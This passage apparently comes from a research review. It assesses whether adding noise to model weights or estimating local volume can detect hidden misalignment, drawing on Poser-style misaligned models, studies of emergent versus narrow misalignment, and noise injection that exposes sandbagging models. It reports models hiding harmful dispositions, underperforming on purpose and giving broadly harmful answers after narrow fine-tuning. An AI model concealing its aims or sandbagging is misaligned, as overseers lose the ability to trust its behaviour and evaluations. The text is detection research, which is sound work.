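After these results and its earlier failure to predict learning from local volume, EleutherAI said it had no current plans to continue this line of research. Its researchers turned instead to how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, arguing that people can read and understand the data, whereas individual weights have no meaning of their own.

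### Estimator, quantity or hypothesis

The failure could lie in the estimator, in local volume itself, or in the hypothesis that hidden misbehaviour is fragile.

The estimator is a poor measure of volume, because averaging over random directions estimates the trace of the Hessian, while volume depends on its determinant. But the hypothesis also predicts that misaligned models are more sensitive to random noise on average, and 25 directions can measure this well. Even if 100 equally steep directions accounted for all the curvature, the average over 25 random directions would typically be within about 3 percent of the true value. The test is reasonable evidence against greater average sensitivity in these models, at least for small changes in output, but very little evidence about their true volumes.

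Local volume may also be the wrong quantity, because it depends on everything a model does on the test inputs. Suppose an aligned model's behaviour depends on a million equally steep directions in weight space, and hidden reasoning adds another 1,000. The mean curvature rises by 0.1 percent, so the typical distance to the edge of the region falls by 0.05 percent. With 13 billion weights, this lowers the estimated volume by about 2.8 million orders of magnitude, though the true volume falls by only 4,000 orders if each of the 1,000 directions becomes 10,000 times narrower. Ordinary variation between two fine-tuned models could easily change the typical distance by more than 0.05 percent and hide the effect in the estimate.

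A model can also look robust simply because it is confident. If it gives its chosen answer a probability p, a small change in the difference between the two answers' scores produces a KL divergence proportional to p(1 − p), so the same change produces about nine times as much divergence at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.99. The misaligned models were less confident, which may have helped the activation test but makes their slightly smaller response to weight noise more surprising.

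The two tests also used perturbations of different sizes. In EleutherAI's activation test, the misaligned models stood out only at noise levels of 14 or more on a scale from 0 to 20. Clymer and colleagues found that models began to break down above a level of 7, although the two scales may not match exactly. A weight change that shifts the outputs by 0.01 nats probably disrupts a model much less than that. A fairer comparison would change the outputs by the same amount in both tests and count harmful answers in both. If stronger weight noise then exposed the misaligned models, they would be fragile in a way that a local volume measured at a small tolerance does not detect.

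Another experiment by Clymer and colleagues suggests that moving the weights towards harmful behaviour may reveal more than moving them at random. They fine-tuned both models in each pair to choose harmful actions and predicted that the one that learned faster was misaligned. This was right for 90 percent of pairs when they trained a small add-on at one layer, but for only 63 percent when they trained all the weights. The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because they chose the number of training steps after seeing which gave the best accuracy.

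Finally, these models are a limited test of the hypothesis. Each learned from about 1,200 examples when to choose the harmful option, and that choice may take much less reasoning than scheming does in a capable model. The negative result does not rule out that real schemers are fragile to weight noise, but it removes the main experimental support there might have been for using weight noise as a detector.

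### Narrow and broad misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) also used weight noise, to study why models learn to be harmful in general when being harmful in one field would fit the training data.

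The experiment first required a model misaligned only in medicine. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions, but also misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not produce such a model either. The model still became broadly misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad advice, and at a dilution of one to twelve it gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

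They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + c · KL divergence from the original model on other topics.

With a large enough c, a model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The researchers call this result the narrow solution and the result of training without the penalty the general solution.

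They compared the two solutions for three kinds of add-on at one layer of a 48-layer model. One was a single vector added to the activations. The others were low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product changes a weight matrix. They varied each add-on's length and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a shorter length.

Part of this difference follows from the set-up. Training without the penalty minimises only the medical loss, while training with it minimises the medical loss and the penalty together. If both runs reached their optimum, the narrow solution could not have the lower medical loss. The size of the gap is still informative, because a narrow solution might have fitted the medical data almost equally well.

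To test stability, they replaced each add-on x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, the formula turns x by an angle without changing its length. At ε = 0.5, the angle is 30 degrees. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one, with all three kinds of add-on.

This result supports the claim that the general solution is less sensitive to noise scaled to its length. Such noise is unaffected by scaling one adapter matrix up and the other down, which is an advantage, but it moves a longer add-on further. If the narrow add-on were 1.5 times as long as the general one, the same ε would move it 1.5 times as far, and a quadratic loss with equal curvature would rise 2.25 times as much. The stability result may therefore partly repeat the finding about length. Applying noise of the same absolute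 length to both solutions would separate the two effects.

The test measures average sensitivity within the weights of one small add-on, and a region with higher average curvature can still be larger, so the test also does not show that the general solution has more volume. The single vector has 5,000 entries, so its Hessian has only 25 million entries, and researchers could compute all its eigenvalues and compare determinants as well as traces.

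A separate experiment explains training more convincingly. Soligo and Turner's team started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model drifted back to the general solution with both the single vector and the adapters. So without the penalty, the narrow solution was not a minimum where the optimiser would stay. This conclusion does not depend on noise, length or any estimate of volume.

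It also makes a volume explanation less necessary. The volume hypothesis concerns regions with equal training loss, but here the general solution has a lower loss and the optimiser can reach it from the narrow one. Gradient descent would tend to move to the general solution even if it filled much less of weight space. The loss may be lower because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. If it gives only 95 percent probability to a question being medical, splitting its probability between good and bad advice can add up to about 0.05 nats of loss per answer, which a model that always gives bad advice avoids.

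### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Other studies from 2026 reproduce emergent misalignment but find that it depends heavily on the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model almost completely, and further risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again.

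A solution can therefore appear stable because of how the data look. This problem is less likely to affect Soligo and colleagues' comparison, because both solutions were trained on the same medical answers. However, only the narrow solution was also trained with a penalty on other topics, so the training data still partly differed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question whether there is one general solution. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the further a prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning (average rank correlation −0.73). Rewriting advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

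They also compared the directions in activation space linked to misalignment after training on different datasets. In one model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 15.28 percent. The general solution may therefore be quite different between datasets, and researchers would have to repeat the stability test for each.

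In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better-behaved solutions by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They tried 29 schedules with one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. None clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the finding that narrow solutions fit the data less well, but it is weak evidence about how much of weight space they fill. Even if the runs were independent, a training method that found a good narrow solution one time in ten would find none in 29 runs about 5 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum.

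### Tests that need only one example

Some questions about hidden behaviour can be answered without estimating a volume. If a model fails at a task and a slightly perturbed copy succeeds, the ability was probably present in some form, however rare such copies are. Researchers can test the copy itself, so it does not matter that random directions miss most of the volume. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that adding noise to the weights can raise the scores of models that underperform on purpose.

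A deliberate change to the weights can provide the same kind of evidence. When Soligo and Turner's team used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Lengthening the add-on then brought out broad misalignment, which showed that training had only suppressed it. The researchers only had to find this effect in one direction, not measure how common it was.

Gan and Isola found that noise also improves some ordinary models, so a higher score after adding noise is not enough to show that a model was hiding an ability on purpose. A convincing test needs ordinary models for comparison, and new questions to check that the noisy model wasn't selected for a lucky score.

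Such tests work better for abilities than for motives. A model broken by noise has only about a one in 10^12 chance of guessing all 20 four-way questions correctly, so a high score is strong evidence of ability. But a broken model that chooses at random between a benign and a harmful action will choose the harmful one half the time, so a single harmful choice is almost no evidence about the original model's aims. The activation test in *Poser* was informative because the aligned models changed much less under the same noise.

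Finding nothing is also weak evidence. If none of 300 random perturbations reveals an ability, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of perturbations of that size would reveal it. The true share could be 0.5 percent, 10^−100 or zero.
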